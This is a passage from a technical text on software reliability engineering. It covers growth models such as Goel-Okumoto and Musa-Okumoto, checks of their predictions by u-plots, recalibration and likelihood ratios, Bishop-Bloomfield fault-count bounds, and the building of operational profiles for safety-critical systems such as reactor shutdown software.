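A Musa-Okumoto curve can pass through the same count with the same rate at 300 hours. Solving its two formulas for those values gives λ₀ = 28.5 per hour and θ = 0.0668. This curve reaches the target when 1 + λ₀θt = λ₀/0.0001, or 285,000, and so:

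t = 285,000/(28.5 × 0.0668) ≈ 150,000 hours

Reducing the failure rate by a factor of 500 takes 17 years of continuous testing on the Musa-Okumoto curve, compared with less than four weeks on the Goel-Okumoto curve. On the Goel-Okumoto curve, each failure and its correction lower the rate by 0.01 per hour, so five of them nearly eliminate it. On the Musa-Okumoto curve, each lowers the remaining rate by 6.5%, so the same reduction takes another 93 failures, and the time between them keeps growing.

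The two curves are not equally plausible accounts of one log, because they agree only at 300 hours.

| Hours of testing | Failures, Goel-Okumoto | Failures, Musa-Okumoto | Rate per hour, Goel-Okumoto | Rate per hour, Musa-Okumoto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 16.0 | 0.99 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 44.9 | 0.90 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 63.2 | 78.6 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 86.5 | 89.0 | 0.14 | 0.075 |
| 300 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
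| 921 | 100.0 | 111.8 | 0.0001 | 0.016 |

Anyone with the full log could tell which curve was wrong, because one predicts a single failure in the first hour and the other predicts 16. But early records are often the worst, and Malaiya advises dropping or adjusting early data points collected while the software was still gaining functions. If the usable log began at 200 hours, the curves would predict 8.5 and 6.0 failures over the next 100 hours, and chance could easily produce that difference.

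The same problem appears in a milder form in real failure logs. Malaiya gives hourly failure counts for a 12-hour test, starting with 27 and 16 and totaling 104. He fits the exponential Goel-Okumoto curve and predicts that the software will reach its target of one failure per hour after 15.69 hours. His fitted total, 101.47 failures, is lower than the number testers had already seen. Fitting the curve by maximum likelihood gives a more sensible total of 114 and almost the same finishing time, 15.6 hours. A Musa-Okumoto curve, also fitted by maximum likelihood, gives a finishing time of about 41 hours and fits the counts better, with a likelihood roughly 12 times as high. Malaiya treats 15.69 hours as a lower estimate because, in his experience, the exponential model tends to predict too few total failures.

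Reliability can be predicted without choosing a formula. Miller (1991), in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*, argues that nobody can justify a prediction from a single family of curves. If use is random and steady and every correction is perfect, theory requires only that the failure rate falls, that the fall keeps slowing, and so on through the higher derivatives. Almost any curve with these properties is possible. Miller and Ariela Sofer therefore fit a curve of the required shape to the past failures and calculate its highest and lowest possible continuations. If the rate has only to fall and the fall only to slow, the highest continuation stays at the present rate forever and the lowest is a straight line down to zero. For the Goel-Okumoto curve above, that line meets the target at about 400 hours, so the software could reach the target as early as that or might never reach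 it. Conditions on higher derivatives narrow the range.

### The failures have to come from representative use

A growth model needs an operational profile as much as operational testing does, because the fitted failure rate applies in service only if the test inputs resemble real use. The first step in Musa and Ackerman's procedure is therefore to select test cases in proportion to the frequencies in the profile.

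Suppose that nine in ten demands on the shutdown system in service come from a stopped pump and one in ten from a leak, but testers run equal numbers of each. Late in testing, the software fails on 0.1% of pump demands and 2% of leak demands. The failure probability per demand is then 1.05% in the test log, but would be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29% in service. If the two failure rates were swapped, the figure from the log would still be 1.05%, but the figure in service would be 1.81%. No growth model can distinguish the two cases from the times of failure alone.

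Changing the test plan halfway through is worse, because it can create a trend. If testers begin with hard cases and move on to easy ones, the gaps between failures get longer even if no correction has worked.

Testers sometimes depart from the profile on purpose by not repeating similar cases, which finds faults faster. Musa and Ackerman correct for this with a compression factor, the ratio of the failure rate in testing to the rate in use, and use a factor of two in their example. Malaiya quotes estimates by Musa of 8 to 20 for systems of various sizes and says the factor needs further research. A test rate of 0.1 failures per hour would mean 0.05 in service with a factor of two, but 0.005 with a factor of 20, so a guess at the factor could affect the estimate more than the statistical fit does.

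The requirement persists in newer applications. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), which is about forecasting outages in machine-learning services, lists as one of the Jelinski-Moranda assumptions that software runs in tests as it does in production. In an annex to its recommended practice, IEEE (2008), the professional association of electrical and electronics engineers, quotes the saying "software learns to pass its tests". IEEE adds that testing can't catch a mistake in the specification, because testers check the software against it.

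### Current guidance, tools and newer models

The current edition of the IEEE recommended practice dates from 2016. IEEE (2017) revised the growth models to make them more practical and added guidance on choosing among them. Its annex groups models by whether the fault rate is peaking, decreasing, or rising and then falling, so users check the trend before choosing a model. The document does not specifically cover software safety. IEEE authorised a revision in November 2022, but it is still a draft project. The 2016 edition is now more than ten years old, and IEEE warns that a standard left unrevised for that long may not wholly reflect the state of the art.

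Assessors can fit the classical models with the open-source program presented in *Practical software reliability engineering with the Software Failure and Reliability Assessment Tool* (Nagaraju, Shekar and colleagues, 2019). *A covariate software tool to guide test activity allocation* (Aubertine, Chen and colleagues) extends the approach to covariate models, in which the failure rate also depends on recorded test activity, such as the hours testers spent each week. A week with few failures is then weaker evidence of improvement if hardly anyone was testing. According to UMass Dartmouth's *Software Reliability*, the covariate tool can also predict failures for a planned testing schedule and recommend how to divide the effort to find the most defects. The recommendation is meant for debugging, and following it may move the tests away from the operational profile.

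Researchers have begun to apply covariate models to AI systems. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes models fitted to 90% of a record of failure counts and used to predict the remaining 10%. A safety assessor usually needs to extrapolate further than that.

Two papers examine what can be concluded from a fitted curve. *Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Point Processes in Large Populations* (2026) develops tests that can show whether a failure log is compatible with Jelinski-Moranda or with a generalisation that Littlewood published in 1980. Huynh's *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models* (2026) examines the shape of fitted curves. Using an IBM record of 46 failures over 21 days, Huynh fitted a curve to the first 14 days, which had 30 failures. It predicted 19.1 failures in the last week, and 16 occurred. The fitted failure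 rate rose throughout the first 14 days and began to fall only at day 14.6, after the data used for the fit had ended. The predicted decline therefore came from the formula, not from the record. Huynh also tested a statistical procedure for working out how many times the true curve bends. In 200 simulated histories of one difficult kind, it gave a definite answer 22 times and was wrong in 11 of those.

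In the largest recent comparison, *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025) tested a neural network meant for projects with little data, such as safety-critical systems, which have few defects by design. They generated artificial failure records from four classical models, including Goel-Okumoto, selected those that resembled the project at hand, and trained the network on them to continue the project's curve. For each of 60 real data sets, the network was given the first half of the record and predicted the second. Its median error in the cumulative number of defects was 11.9%, compared with 15.5% for whichever of six classical curves had fitted the first half best. The network was clearly more accurate on 38 data sets and less accurate on 21. Adding more artificial data could reduce its accuracy.

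At 921 hours, the two curves in the worked example predict 100 and 112 failures, a difference of 12%, but their failure rates differ by a factor of 160. An error of 12% in the count is therefore good enough for planning repair work but far too coarse for a reliability claim.

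## Checking a growth model's predictions and knowing where they stop

### Testing predictions instead of fit

In the 1970s, researchers judged their new growth models by how well they fit a short record of failures, according to Shape of Code's *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025). A good fit is weak evidence that a model predicts well, because the modeller chose its parameters to match those same failures. Abdel-Ghaly (1986), in *Analysis of Predictive Quality of Software Reliability Models*, notes that a prediction also depends on how the assessor estimates the parameters and turns the estimates into a forecast. A realistic model can still predict badly if either step is done poorly. Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, blamed the Jelinski-Moranda model's poor results on maximum-likelihood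 estimation. Their Bayesian version predicted better on every Musa data set they tried.

An assessor can test a model's predictions using only the failure log. The assessor fits the model to the early gaps between failures, predicts the next gap, and compares the prediction with the gap that followed. The assessor then adds that gap to the data, refits the model, and predicts the one after it. Each of these one-step-ahead predictions is a full probability distribution, so the assessor needs a way to compare a distribution with a single observed value.

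### The u-plot

In the log of 24 failures used above, the failure rate estimated with the Jelinski-Moranda model after the 20th failure was 0.34 per hour. The 21st failure came 3.5 hours later. The model's predicted probability of a failure within that time, called u, was 1 − e^(−0.34 × 3.5) = 0.70.

If a model's predictions are right, its values of u scatter evenly between 0 and 1. A tenth of the gaps should turn out shorter than the time to which the model gave a 10% chance of failure, half should be shorter than the predicted median, and so on. Brocklehurst (1995), in *Software Reliability Prediction*, describes how to check this:

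1. Calculate u for every one-step-ahead prediction.
2. Sort the n values from smallest to largest.
3. Draw a staircase from left to right that rises by 1/(n + 1) at each value.
4. Compare it with the diagonal line from 0 to 1, and measure the largest vertical distance between the two.

If the staircase lies above the diagonal, too many values are small, which means failures came sooner than predicted and the model was optimistic. A staircase below the diagonal means the model was pessimistic. The Kolmogorov test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap this large between the staircase and the diagonal.

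If a model always estimates half the true failure rate, 75% of the gaps between failures will be shorter than the predicted median, and the staircase will lie about 0.25 above the diagonal at its midpoint. With 30 predictions from an accurate model, chance produces a distance of more than about 0.24 only 5% of the time. The assessor therefore needs about 30 predictions for a better than even chance of detecting an error of a factor of two, and a safety-critical program that fails five times in testing yields too few.

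A model that is optimistic early in testing and pessimistic later may still have a good u-plot, because sorting the values discards their order and lets the errors cancel out. Brocklehurst uses a second plot, the y-plot, to detect this. The assessor converts each u to −ln(1 − u), keeps the values in their original order, and plots the running total as a fraction of the final total. If the plot is far from the diagonal, the model's errors changed during testing, so the model has not captured the trend.

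### The prequential likelihood ratio

A model can pass both tests and still be poor if its predictions swing between much too high and much too low. The prequential likelihood ratio compares two models more generally. For each gap, the assessor takes the probability density that each model gave in advance to the length that occurred. Each model's score is the product of its densities over all the predictions, and the ratio of the scores shows which model has predicted better.

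For the 21st failure, the Jelinski-Moranda model gave a density of 0.34 × e^(−0.34 × 3.5) = 0.103. A model that assumes no improvement uses the average rate so far, 20 failures in 44.1 hours or 0.454 per hour, and gives a density of 0.093. The ratio is 1.1 in favour of Jelinski-Moranda, which is negligible on its own. If the ratio kept rising as the ratios for later predictions were multiplied in, the assessor would have good reason to prefer Jelinski-Moranda.

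The ratio ranks models but doesn't show whether even the best one predicts well, so the assessor still needs the u-plot. Brocklehurst reports that the best model often changes as the data accumulate, and tests a "meta-predictor" that automatically chooses among the models at each step.

### Recalibration

If a model's errors are consistent, the assessor can use them to correct its next prediction. Suppose the model that halves the failure rate gives a 50% chance of failure in the next 20 hours. On its u-plot, 75% of past values were 0.5 or less, so events that it called 50% likely happened 75% of the time. The assessor therefore changes the 50% to 75%. In general, if F(t) is the model's predicted probability of failure by time t and G is the u-plot of its past predictions, with the steps joined into a continuous line, the recalibrated prediction is:

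F*(t) = G(F(t))

In this example, applying the correction at every t recovers the true distribution exactly and lowers the predicted median from 20 hours to 10. With real data, G is only an estimate. The method works when the model has a bad u-plot and a good y-plot, meaning that the model is biased but its bias is steady. Brocklehurst, Chan and colleagues (1990), in *Recalibrating software reliability models*, found that the method improved predictions in simulations.

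In the first tests of recalibration, the u-plots improved, but the recalibrated predictions were worse than the originals by the prequential likelihood ratio. The suspected reason was that a line made of joined steps changes slope abruptly, which makes the probability densities jump. Brocklehurst's recalibration uses a smooth curve, a spline, instead. The recalibrated predictions are still genuine predictions, so the assessor can test them in the same way as the originals.

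Recalibration is much less useful for very small probabilities. Thirty accurate past predictions yield only about one value of u below 0.03 on average, so they provide almost no information for correcting a predicted one-in-a-thousand chance of failure on the next mission.

### What the comparisons found

Abdel-Ghaly tested models on 18 records of times between failures, including several of Musa's systems and one from British Aerospace, and on 11 records of failure counts. The models' accuracy varied so much between records that he concluded none could be trusted everywhere. Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986), in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, therefore gave users a way to choose a model for their own data instead of trying to name a best one. Brocklehurst and Littlewood (1992), in *New ways to get accurate reliability measures*, demonstrated the u-plot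 and the likelihood ratio on three more sets of real failures.

Brocklehurst's thesis covers eight standard models, including the four described above, and some simpler methods that do not assume a formula for the trend. She analysed seven data sets in detail. Some came from one person's use of a workstation over four years, with time measured in hours at the machine and only the first failure from each fault counted. She recommends applying a small number of models, recalibrating them and using the meta-predictor to choose among them. The resulting predictions will probably be about as accurate as those of the best single method, which nobody could have identified in advance.

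These findings apply to predictions of the next failure, but a safety assessor usually has to look much further ahead. The two curves that agreed at 300 hours would predict nearly the same time to the next failure, although their estimates of when the software would reach the target differed by a factor of about 160. An assessor therefore can't choose between them based on a good record of predicting the next failure.

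Littlewood (2025) wrote in a mailing-list post, *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, that newer models had brought only very minor gains in accuracy, and agreed that published failure data was still scarce. Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* (2024) also cites the lack of data as one reason it is hard to tell whether a good general model exists.

### Diminishing returns

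Even an accurate growth model can only measure the reliability that debugging has achieved, and debugging becomes less productive as it goes on. Littlewood and Strigini show these diminishing returns with failure data from testing a command-and-control system. They used a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next failure at ten points in the test, with all times measured in seconds of execution.

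| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to failure | Test time divided by mean time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 50 | 10,089 | 375.0 | 26.9 |
| 60 | 12,560 | 392.5 | 32.0 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37.0 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490.4 | 41.9 |
| 90 | 29,361 | 617.3 | 47.7 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 110 | 49,416 | 841.6 | 58.7 |
| 120 | 56,485 | 896.4 | 63.0 |
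| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew only 3.6-fold, roughly as the square root of the test time. At the end, after nearly 21 hours of execution, the software was still failing about every 18 minutes. If the same relationship continued, reaching a mean time to failure of 100 hours would take about 150 years of execution.

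This is one program analysed with one model, but Littlewood reports the same pattern in every data set his research centre had analysed. In another system, where engineers corrected both software and hardware design faults during operation, the failure rate had fallen to about 0.01 per hour after several hundred failures. The curve was flattening, and he could not tell whether the rate would eventually approach zero or level off once corrections introduced new faults as fast as they removed old ones.

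Testing brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most frequent failures tend to appear first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and correcting them lowers the failure rate less. Suppose a program has two faults, one causing a failure every ten hours on average and the other every 1,000 hours. In the first ten hours, the first fault has a 63% chance of appearing and the second a 1% chance. Removing the first lowers the failure rate from 0.101 to 0.001 per hour. Testers must then wait another 1,000 hours on average for the second, and correcting it lowers the rate by only 0.001 per hour. A better statistical model cannot overcome this, because there is too little information about the remaining faults.

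### Extrapolating to aviation levels

Butler and Finelli calculated how far a growth model would reduce the testing needed for flight-control software. They used an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, which measured the failure probability of six programs as faults were removed. For the program called A1, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six recorded stages. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities:

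ln p = 0.2358 − 1.415n

Here p is the rate at which the n-th fault appears, and each correction divides it by about four. The target was 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, the same as in the life-testing calculation for a system with ten inputs a second. On the fitted line, the 24th fault is the first with a rate below the target, so testers have to find and remove the first 23.

The 23rd fault causes a failure on about 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ of inputs, so testers would need about 1.07 × 10¹⁴ inputs to see it. At a tenth of a second each, this takes about 340,000 years, not counting the time to find the other 22. For the other five programs, the wait for the last fault ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Life testing would take 1.14 million years to produce one failure, so the growth model shortens the wait for A1 by a factor of only 3.4. It can't shorten the wait much more, because testers must still see a fault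 whose failure rate is only just above the target.

Those figures assume that the fitted line holds exactly over another eleven orders of magnitude. That seems unlikely, because the failure probability fell by a factor of 3.4 over the last three corrections to A1, whereas the line predicts a factor of 70.

Testing a slower system takes less time, but still too long. With one input a minute, a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and tests that run 1,000 times faster than real operation, A1 would need 17 corrections, and the last fault would take 42 years to appear. Across all six programs, that time ranges from 19 to 66 years.

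Growth models can still contribute to a safety case alongside other evidence. Schneidewind (1997), in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, reports that reliability predictions increased trust in the Space Shuttle's flight software. He combined them with software safety criteria, a risk analysis and rules for when to stop testing.

### The last correction

Diminishing returns may be tolerable for a shutdown system with a modest reliability target. Littlewood considers the risk of a bad correction the most serious objection to using growth models for safety-critical software, whatever the target. A correction can introduce a new fault, which may be much larger than the original.

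Suppose a growth model estimates the shutdown software's pfd as 0.0001 after the latest correction, assuming that the correction worked. If there is a 1% chance that the correction introduced a fault causing failure on one demand in ten, that possibility adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the expected pfd, which is ten times the model's estimate.

Growth models can allow for ineffective corrections, as the Jelinski-Moranda variant described above does. A correction that adds a fault is much harder to represent, because the model also needs a distribution for the size of the new fault. Models that average setbacks into the trend describe a typical correction, but the assessor is concerned with the particular correction in the delivered program. Littlewood points out that the failures recorded before this correction provide no direct evidence about it.

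The record of earlier corrections helps only a little. Even if 100 earlier corrections had all worked, the assessor could claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of corrections are bad, which is too weak for the shutdown software in the example. Littlewood sees no good basis for high confidence except running the corrected version for a long time without a failure, which amounts to operational testing.

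### A worst-case bound from the number of faults

Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield found a way to put an upper bound on the failure rate without fitting a curve or knowing when any failure occurred. Their formula needs only the time the software has been in use, T, and an estimate of the number of faults at the start, N. Bishop sets out the argument in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*.

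Consider one fault that causes failures at a rate λ per hour, which developers will remove as soon as it appears. The probability that it is still in the program after T hours is e^(−λT). Its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is therefore:

λe^(−λT)

If λ is large, the fault has almost certainly gone. If λ is small, it is probably still there but does little harm. The worst case lies in between. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives:

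e^(−λT)(1 − λT) = 0, and therefore λ = 1/T

The contribution of the worst possible fault is then 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more, whatever its size, so the expected failure rate of a program that started with N faults is at most:

N/(eT)

With ten faults and 1,000 hours of use, the bound is 10/(2.718 × 1,000) = 0.0037 failures per hour, or one failure every 272 hours. Reducing it to 0.0001 per hour would take about 36,800 hours of use, or 4.2 years. For separate demands, T is the number of demands and the bound is a probability of failure on demand (pfd).

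For the log of 24 failures, the Goel-Okumoto estimate of 31.9 faults and the 70.7 hours of testing give a worst-case bound of 0.166 per hour. This is only slightly worse than the model's own estimate of 0.156, so an assessor who knew only the number of faults and the test time would have reached nearly the same figure.

The bound applies to the failure rate averaged over all the ways testing might have gone, and it is not a confidence bound. In the worst case with ten faults, each fault has a rate of 0.001 per hour and a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 hours of testing. There is a 53% probability that four or more survive, which would put the program's failure rate above the bound of 0.0037 per hour.

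The formula assumes that removing one fault does not affect the rates of the others, that use stays the same over time, and that developers correct every fault at its first failure. Bad corrections can make the failure rate rise and fall in a saw-tooth pattern. The bound also depends on the accuracy of N, the estimated number of faults. Tripling N triples the bound, and Frankl and colleagues observed that it is often unclear what to count as one fault.

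Bishop describes three checks. For a commercial teleswitch, a remotely controlled switch, he set N at 50% more than the number of faults reported and compared the bound with the product's reliability in the field. Reliability dropped suddenly after 0.1 years of use, possibly because field trials had ended and full operation had begun.

The other two checks used programs with known faults, whose failure rates Bishop's team had measured one at a time. One program, with 12 known faults, decides when to shut down a reactor. The other, a European Space Agency program with 28, calculates the performance of antennas. Bishop used these rates to calculate how reliability would grow if testers removed each fault when it appeared. The reactor program's expected failure probability stayed below the bound under three different input profiles, and the antenna program's results were also consistent with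 the theory. Both calculations assumed perfect corrections, so they could not test that assumption.

### What a change of profile does to the bound

A fault that testers rarely had a chance to trigger may cause frequent failures when use changes, and the bound N/(eT) then no longer applies. Bishop adjusts the bound by measuring how often each section of code runs in testing and in operation. He divides each section's rate in operation by its rate in testing, averages these ratios weighted by section length, and multiplies the bound by the average.

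For example, a program might have three sections of ten lines each: an opening that always runs and two branches. If testing sends 99% of inputs down the first branch and operation sends half down each, the ratios are 1, 0.505 and 50. Their average is 17.2, which would raise the bound in the earlier example from 0.0037 to 0.063 failures per hour. If testing instead splits inputs equally between the branches and operation sends 99% down one of them, the average ratio is exactly 1 and the bound does not change.

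The effect was larger in the reactor program. When Bishop took test inputs mostly from the middle of their range and operational inputs mostly from the extremes, the bound rose by a factor of 346. When he spread the test inputs evenly over the range, the bound rose by at most 21% for the profiles he tried. The difference came mainly from code that checks for extreme values, which the mid-range tests rarely or never reached.

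This adjustment needs further assumptions, for example that faults are equally likely in every line and that a fault's failure rate is proportional to how often its section runs. The second assumption can fail even when the sections run equally often, because the values passing through them may differ. Bishop suggests adding tests of rarely used code to make the bound less sensitive to changes in use, but does not recommend giving up tests based on a realistic profile.

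## Building the operational profile

A profile has to give every possible demand a probability, but there are far too many demands to list. Testers therefore describe some of the probabilities with formulas, divide the demands into subdomains with one probability each, or build a generator that produces demands in realistic proportions. Most real profiles combine these methods.

### Musa's procedure

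The best-known procedure comes from Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*. It works down from the organisations that buy the software to the tasks that the program performs:

1. *Customers.* List the types of organisation that will acquire the software, and estimate each type's share of use.
2. *Users.* For each type of customer, list the kinds of people who will operate the software, including maintenance staff.
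3. *System modes.* Identify conditions in which the software is used differently, such as normal running, overload or maintenance.
4. *Functions.* List the tasks that users want done in each mode, as the requirements describe them.
5. *Operations.* Translate the functions into tasks as the finished program carries them out. One function may become several operations.

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a programmed rate. The table follows one example operation through the five steps, using invented figures. In this operation, a nurse changes the dose while the pump is running on its battery, without pausing the infusion.

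| Step | Hospitals | Home care |
|---|---|---|
| Customers: share of all tasks | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Users: share of those tasks done by nurses | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Modes: share of those done on battery power | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Functions: share of those that change the dose | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Operations: share of those done without a pause | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Product of the five shares | 0.0114 | 0.00225 |

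Adding the two products gives 0.01365, so a test of 5,000 tasks should include about 68 of this kind. Each share applies only to the tasks that remain after the rows above it. Multiplying overall averages instead can produce impossible cases. In Strigini and Littlewood's hypothetical hospital software, 45% of patients are male and 10% are pregnant, so a test generator that treated sex and pregnancy as independent would make 4.5% of its patients pregnant men.

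*An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Williams, 2014) presents a shorter version that Musa taught later. Testers list whatever can start an operation, list the operations that each of these initiators can start, and ask an expert to check the list. They then estimate how often each operation occurs and divide each estimate by the total. Besides people, initiators can include external systems and the software itself, according to *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999), one of Musa's slides. For a shutdown system, the main initiator is the reactor.

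Musa's standard example is a call-forwarding service with 11 operations. The most common, an answered voice call to a subscriber without a pager, makes up 21% of use and gets 105 of 500 test cases. Adding a subscriber makes up 0.05%, which would give it a quarter of a test case, so Musa requires at least one test case for every operation.

The figure of 500 is the number of test cases to write, which is separate from the number of demands to run. During the main test, testers draw cases at random, in the profile's proportions, and return each one to the pool after use. Repeating a case can expose faults that depend on load or timing. But if a program's behaviour depends only on its inputs, rerunning a case adds no information, so 500 cases run ten times each do not count as 5,000 demands. A reliability estimate therefore needs fresh inputs within each operation.

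Building an operational profile takes modest effort. Williams puts it at about half a staff hour per operation and says a profile typically has between 20 and several hundred operations, so one with 200 would take about 100 staff hours. Profiles for small products take one to two weeks, and those for later releases take less time.

The main benefit Musa claims is that developers can allocate effort by use, so that if testing stops early, the most-used operations have been tested most. Williams illustrates this with two operations, A with 90% of use and B with 10%. Each has ten faults, every fault takes an hour to find and fix, and the testers have ten hours. Dividing the time equally leaves five faults in each, or 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5 when weighted by use. Dividing it nine to one leaves 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. Using all ten hours on A would leave only 1.0, however, so following the profile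 isn't the best way to debug even in this example, and its proper justification is that it supports a reliability estimate.

Industrial users had to adapt the procedure. Juhlin (1992), in *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability*, found that AT&T's customers used its products in too many ways to test every one. He split the profile into a configuration profile, which describes how customers set up the system, and a usage profile, which describes what they do with it. This reduced the variety to a set of test environments that a commercial project could build.

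### Markov usage models

A list of operations gives their frequencies but not their order, and a program that keeps state between operations may fail only on a certain sequence. The Markov-chain usage models of Cleanroom engineering also represent order. Poore and Trammell (1999), in *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems*, describe how to build one. The modeller identifies the states of use and the possible moves between them, then gives each move a probability. Testers generate each test by a random walk through the model, from the start of a session to its end.

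Suppose that while the infusion pump is running, the next event is a dose change with probability 0.3, an alarm with probability 0.1, or the end of the session with probability 0.6. After a dose change, the infusion resumes. If a is the probability that a session includes an alarm, then:

a = 0.1 + 0.3a, and therefore a = 0.1/0.7 = 0.143

One session in seven should therefore include an alarm. Poore and Trammell recommend reviewing such figures with users, and nurses can judge this one before anyone writes code.

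Giving equal probabilities to all the moves out of a state is not a neutral choice for a reliability estimate, although Poore and Trammell regard it as mathematically neutral when nothing is known about usage. In the pump model, equal probabilities would put an alarm in half of all sessions. If the modeller then split the end of a session into "completed" and "stopped early", the figure would fall to a third, although nothing about the pump or its users had changed. Poore and Trammell also offer a better option, recording only what is known and using an optimisation program to set the remaining values. If alarms make up between 5% and 15% of events and dose changes stay at 30%, between 7% and 21% of sessions include an alarm.

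In a Markov chain, the next move depends only on the current state. If nurses respond differently to an alarm that follows a dose change, the modeller therefore has to split "infusing" into two states, one for the original dose and one for a changed dose. Such splits can quickly make a model large.

### Usage logs and simulators

If an earlier version of the system is already in use, testers can replay its recorded inputs without writing down a profile. Strigini and Littlewood consider this the best method where it is possible. Testers can also run new control software beside the old system on live sensor readings and investigate every difference between their outputs.

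Recorded inputs are less realistic if the new software behaves differently from the system in use when they were recorded. The new software would have steered the plant differently, and users given a faster way to do a task may change their habits. A shutdown system may also have too few records. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of a plant that has met its shutdown conditions only ten times, providing ten realistic demands. They would run all ten as a check, but the other test demands have to come from another source.

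A simulator can supply the rest by calculating the plant's behavior from physical laws and drawing at random whatever those laws do not determine, such as the wind acting on a missile. The simulated plant responds to the software's outputs, so each later input depends on what this particular program has already done. The simulator can also serve as an oracle, for example by checking whether a temperature stayed within its limits. In the reactor case that Littlewood and Wright describe, the parties agreed that the operator's simulator produced statistically representative demands.

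If the teams that wrote the simulator and the software both misunderstood how the plant behaves in the same way, tests on the simulator will not reveal the error. A simulator can also get the timing wrong. Strigini and Littlewood describe a program that takes one of the messages waiting for it. If the simulator runs slower than the real plant, usually only one message is waiting, so the tests rarely exercise the program's choice between several. Timing matters less for software that reads all its sensors at fixed intervals.

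Standard statistical tests, such as the Kolmogorov test used for the u-plot, can check whether the generated demands follow the intended distribution. They can detect a faulty generator, but not an intended distribution that differs from real use.

### The two-stage profile of a reactor protection system

Testers of a reactor protection system can generate each demand in two stages. They draw an accident scenario, such as a pipe break, and then draw its details, such as the size and place of the break and the reactor's power at the time. A thermal-hydraulic model, like the one in the Advanced Test Reactor study, turns these details into the temperatures, pressures and flows that the software reads. The probability of a particular demand x is:

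p(x) = Σ P(scenario i) · p(x | scenario i)

The details within a scenario also depend on one another. A small pipe cannot have a large break, for example, so testers cannot sample a break's location and size independently.

A probabilistic risk assessment gives the yearly frequency of each scenario, and dividing that frequency by the total gives the scenario's share of demands. This table uses invented frequencies for a plant with about one demand a year.

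| Scenario | Frequency per year | Share of demands | Expected number in 5,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant pump stops | 0.8 | 80% | 4,000 |
| Loss of outside power | 0.199 | 19.9% | 995 |
| Small pipe break | 0.001 | 0.1% | 5 |
| Large pipe break | 0.00001 | 0.001% | 0.05 |

Analysts can use the plant's own records to estimate how often pumps stop and power is lost. For rarer events, they pool the experience of many similar reactors. If 3,000 reactor-years passed without a break, dividing 3 by 3,000 would give an upper bound of 0.001 breaks per reactor-year with 95% confidence.

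No fleet has run long enough for analysts to measure a frequency of 0.00001 per year directly, so they estimate it from events they can observe or calculate. If serious cracks appear once in 100 years, inspectors miss one in ten, and one missed crack in 100 leads to a large break, the frequency is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year. Analysts also ask experts, as the NRC did for pipe breaks of different sizes. Such figures may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

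An assessor can check how much an error in the profile would matter. Failing on every large break would add only 0.00001 to the software's pfd, or 1% of a target of 0.001. If large breaks were 100 times as frequent as the analysts thought, the same failures would add 0.001, which is the whole target.

### What counts as one demand

The definition of a demand determines how many tests the assessor can claim. For shutdown software, a demand is a whole accident rather than a single sensor reading, because the plant needs one shutdown per accident and successive readings are almost identical. Suppose the software reads its sensors ten times a second and each simulated accident lasts a minute. Eight accidents without a failure count as eight demands, which support a pfd bound of only 0.44 at 99% confidence. Counting their 4,800 readings as separate demands would wrongly support a bound of 0.001,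 which requires 4,603 failure-free demands at the same confidence level.

Strigini and Littlewood recommend choosing a stretch of operation long enough to be independent of the next in real use. For a spacecraft, this may be a whole mission or one phase of it. For a reactor, Littlewood and Wright define a demand as a set of circumstances in which the reactor has to shut down and then stay in a safe state. A test that stops when the control rods drop would miss a later failure to keep the reactor safe.

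Some systems have no obvious boundary between demands. For example, each call through a telephone exchange changes the exchange's internal records, so successive calls are not strictly independent. Strigini and Littlewood suggest that calls far apart in time are practically independent, because most effects of a call are short-lived. Testers should check this claim against the system's design. If tests are more alike than the assessor assumes, and tend to succeed or fail together, the estimated failure probability per run may be too low.

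The state of the software before the demand is also part of the input. A shutdown program may run for a year before a demand occurs, while its testers restart it every ten minutes. If it counts milliseconds with a 32-bit counter that overflows after 49.7 days, none of those tests will reach the overflow. Leaving the software running between tests gives more realistic internal states, but one test may then affect the next.

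Operators can reduce this problem by restarting the software regularly in service too. With a restart every month, the counter never overflows, and testers need to cover only the states that can arise within a month. For each test, they can choose a random time since the last restart, between zero and 30 days, and load the matching internal state, provided they know how that state develops. Strigini and Littlewood also treat conditions outside the program as inputs to consider, such as the load on the computer and its free disk space.

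### Dividing the demands, and keeping the rare ones

Good subdomains group demands that are about equally likely to make the software fail. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a paper on systems of language models, divides demands by features that predict difficulty. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of control software that behaves very differently in a narrow temperature range that occurs 1% of the time. They would make that range a separate subdomain so that chance or a poor random number generator can't leave it out of the test.

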